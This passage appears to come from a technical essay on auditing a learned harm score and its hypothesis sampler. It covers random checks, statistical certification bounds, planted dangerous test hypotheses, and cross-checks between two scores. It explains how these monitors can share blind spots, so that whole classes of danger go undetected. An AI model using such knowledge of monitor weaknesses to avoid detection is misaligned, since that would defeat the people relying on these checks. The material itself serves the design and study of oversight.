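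*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses the apple-tasting version of this remedy. Its learner predicts when a simple rule would disagree with an expert, and normally finds out whether it was right only when it queries the expert. The STAP algorithm therefore also queries the expert in a random share of the cases where the learner predicts agreement. The learner keeps a separate error count for each action the rule might recommend, so that common actions don't hide errors on rare ones. A harm score could similarly have a separate allowance of random checks for each broad kind of hypothesis.

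Reserved draws also make it possible to state a bound that allows for missed dangers. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove one for control systems, using a true failure test and a mixture of nominal and targeted draws. If W is the largest possible weight and V the sample variance of the N weighted results, then with 95% confidence the failure probability is at most

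average + √(7.4 V/N) + 8.6 W/(N − 1).

When half the draws are nominal, W is 2, so the bound can't fall below about 17/N. After 1,000 checks, the bound is at least 1.7%, even if all of them are safe. A plain test of 1,000 nominal draws with no failures would give a bound of 0.3%. The mixture does better only with large samples that contain failures, where the targeted draws reduce V. In a test on adaptive cruise control, Dietrich and colleagues found that the gap between their bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the plain test.

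### Checks that can expose a bad score

Random checks find rare errors slowly, so it makes sense to test the score on hypotheses known to be dangerous. Engineers can write these hypotheses, keep them out of the training data, and see what scores they get. They can also test the sampler by computing the trajectory balance loss on a route to each hypothesis. A low score on one of these hypotheses is clear evidence of a problem, and one such failure is more informative than thousands of routine checks on recognised dangers.

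A pass is weaker evidence. If 60 planted hypotheses all get high scores, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate among hypotheses of that sort is below 5%. But people can plant only the dangers they have thought of, and the people who built the training set probably thought of the same ones. Once the planted hypotheses are in the training data, passing the same test again shows very little.

Another check compares two scores trained separately, ideally on different data and by different teams. Any hypothesis that one score rates as dangerous and the other as harmless goes to the judge. The overlap also gives an estimate of how many dangers both have missed, by the mark and recapture method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the first score finds 80 confirmed dangers, the second finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. If the two scores miss dangers independently, there are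 about 80 × 60/48 = 100 in total. Together they have found 92, so about 8 remain unfound.

That estimate depends on the assumption of independence. If there were another 100 dangers of a kind that neither score can detect, the counts would still be 80, 60 and 48, and the estimate would still be 8. Two networks trained on similar descriptions of past accidents could easily miss the same kind of danger. The judge could miss it too if it is a larger model trained on the same material, and then neither retraining nor any of these corrections would reveal the error.
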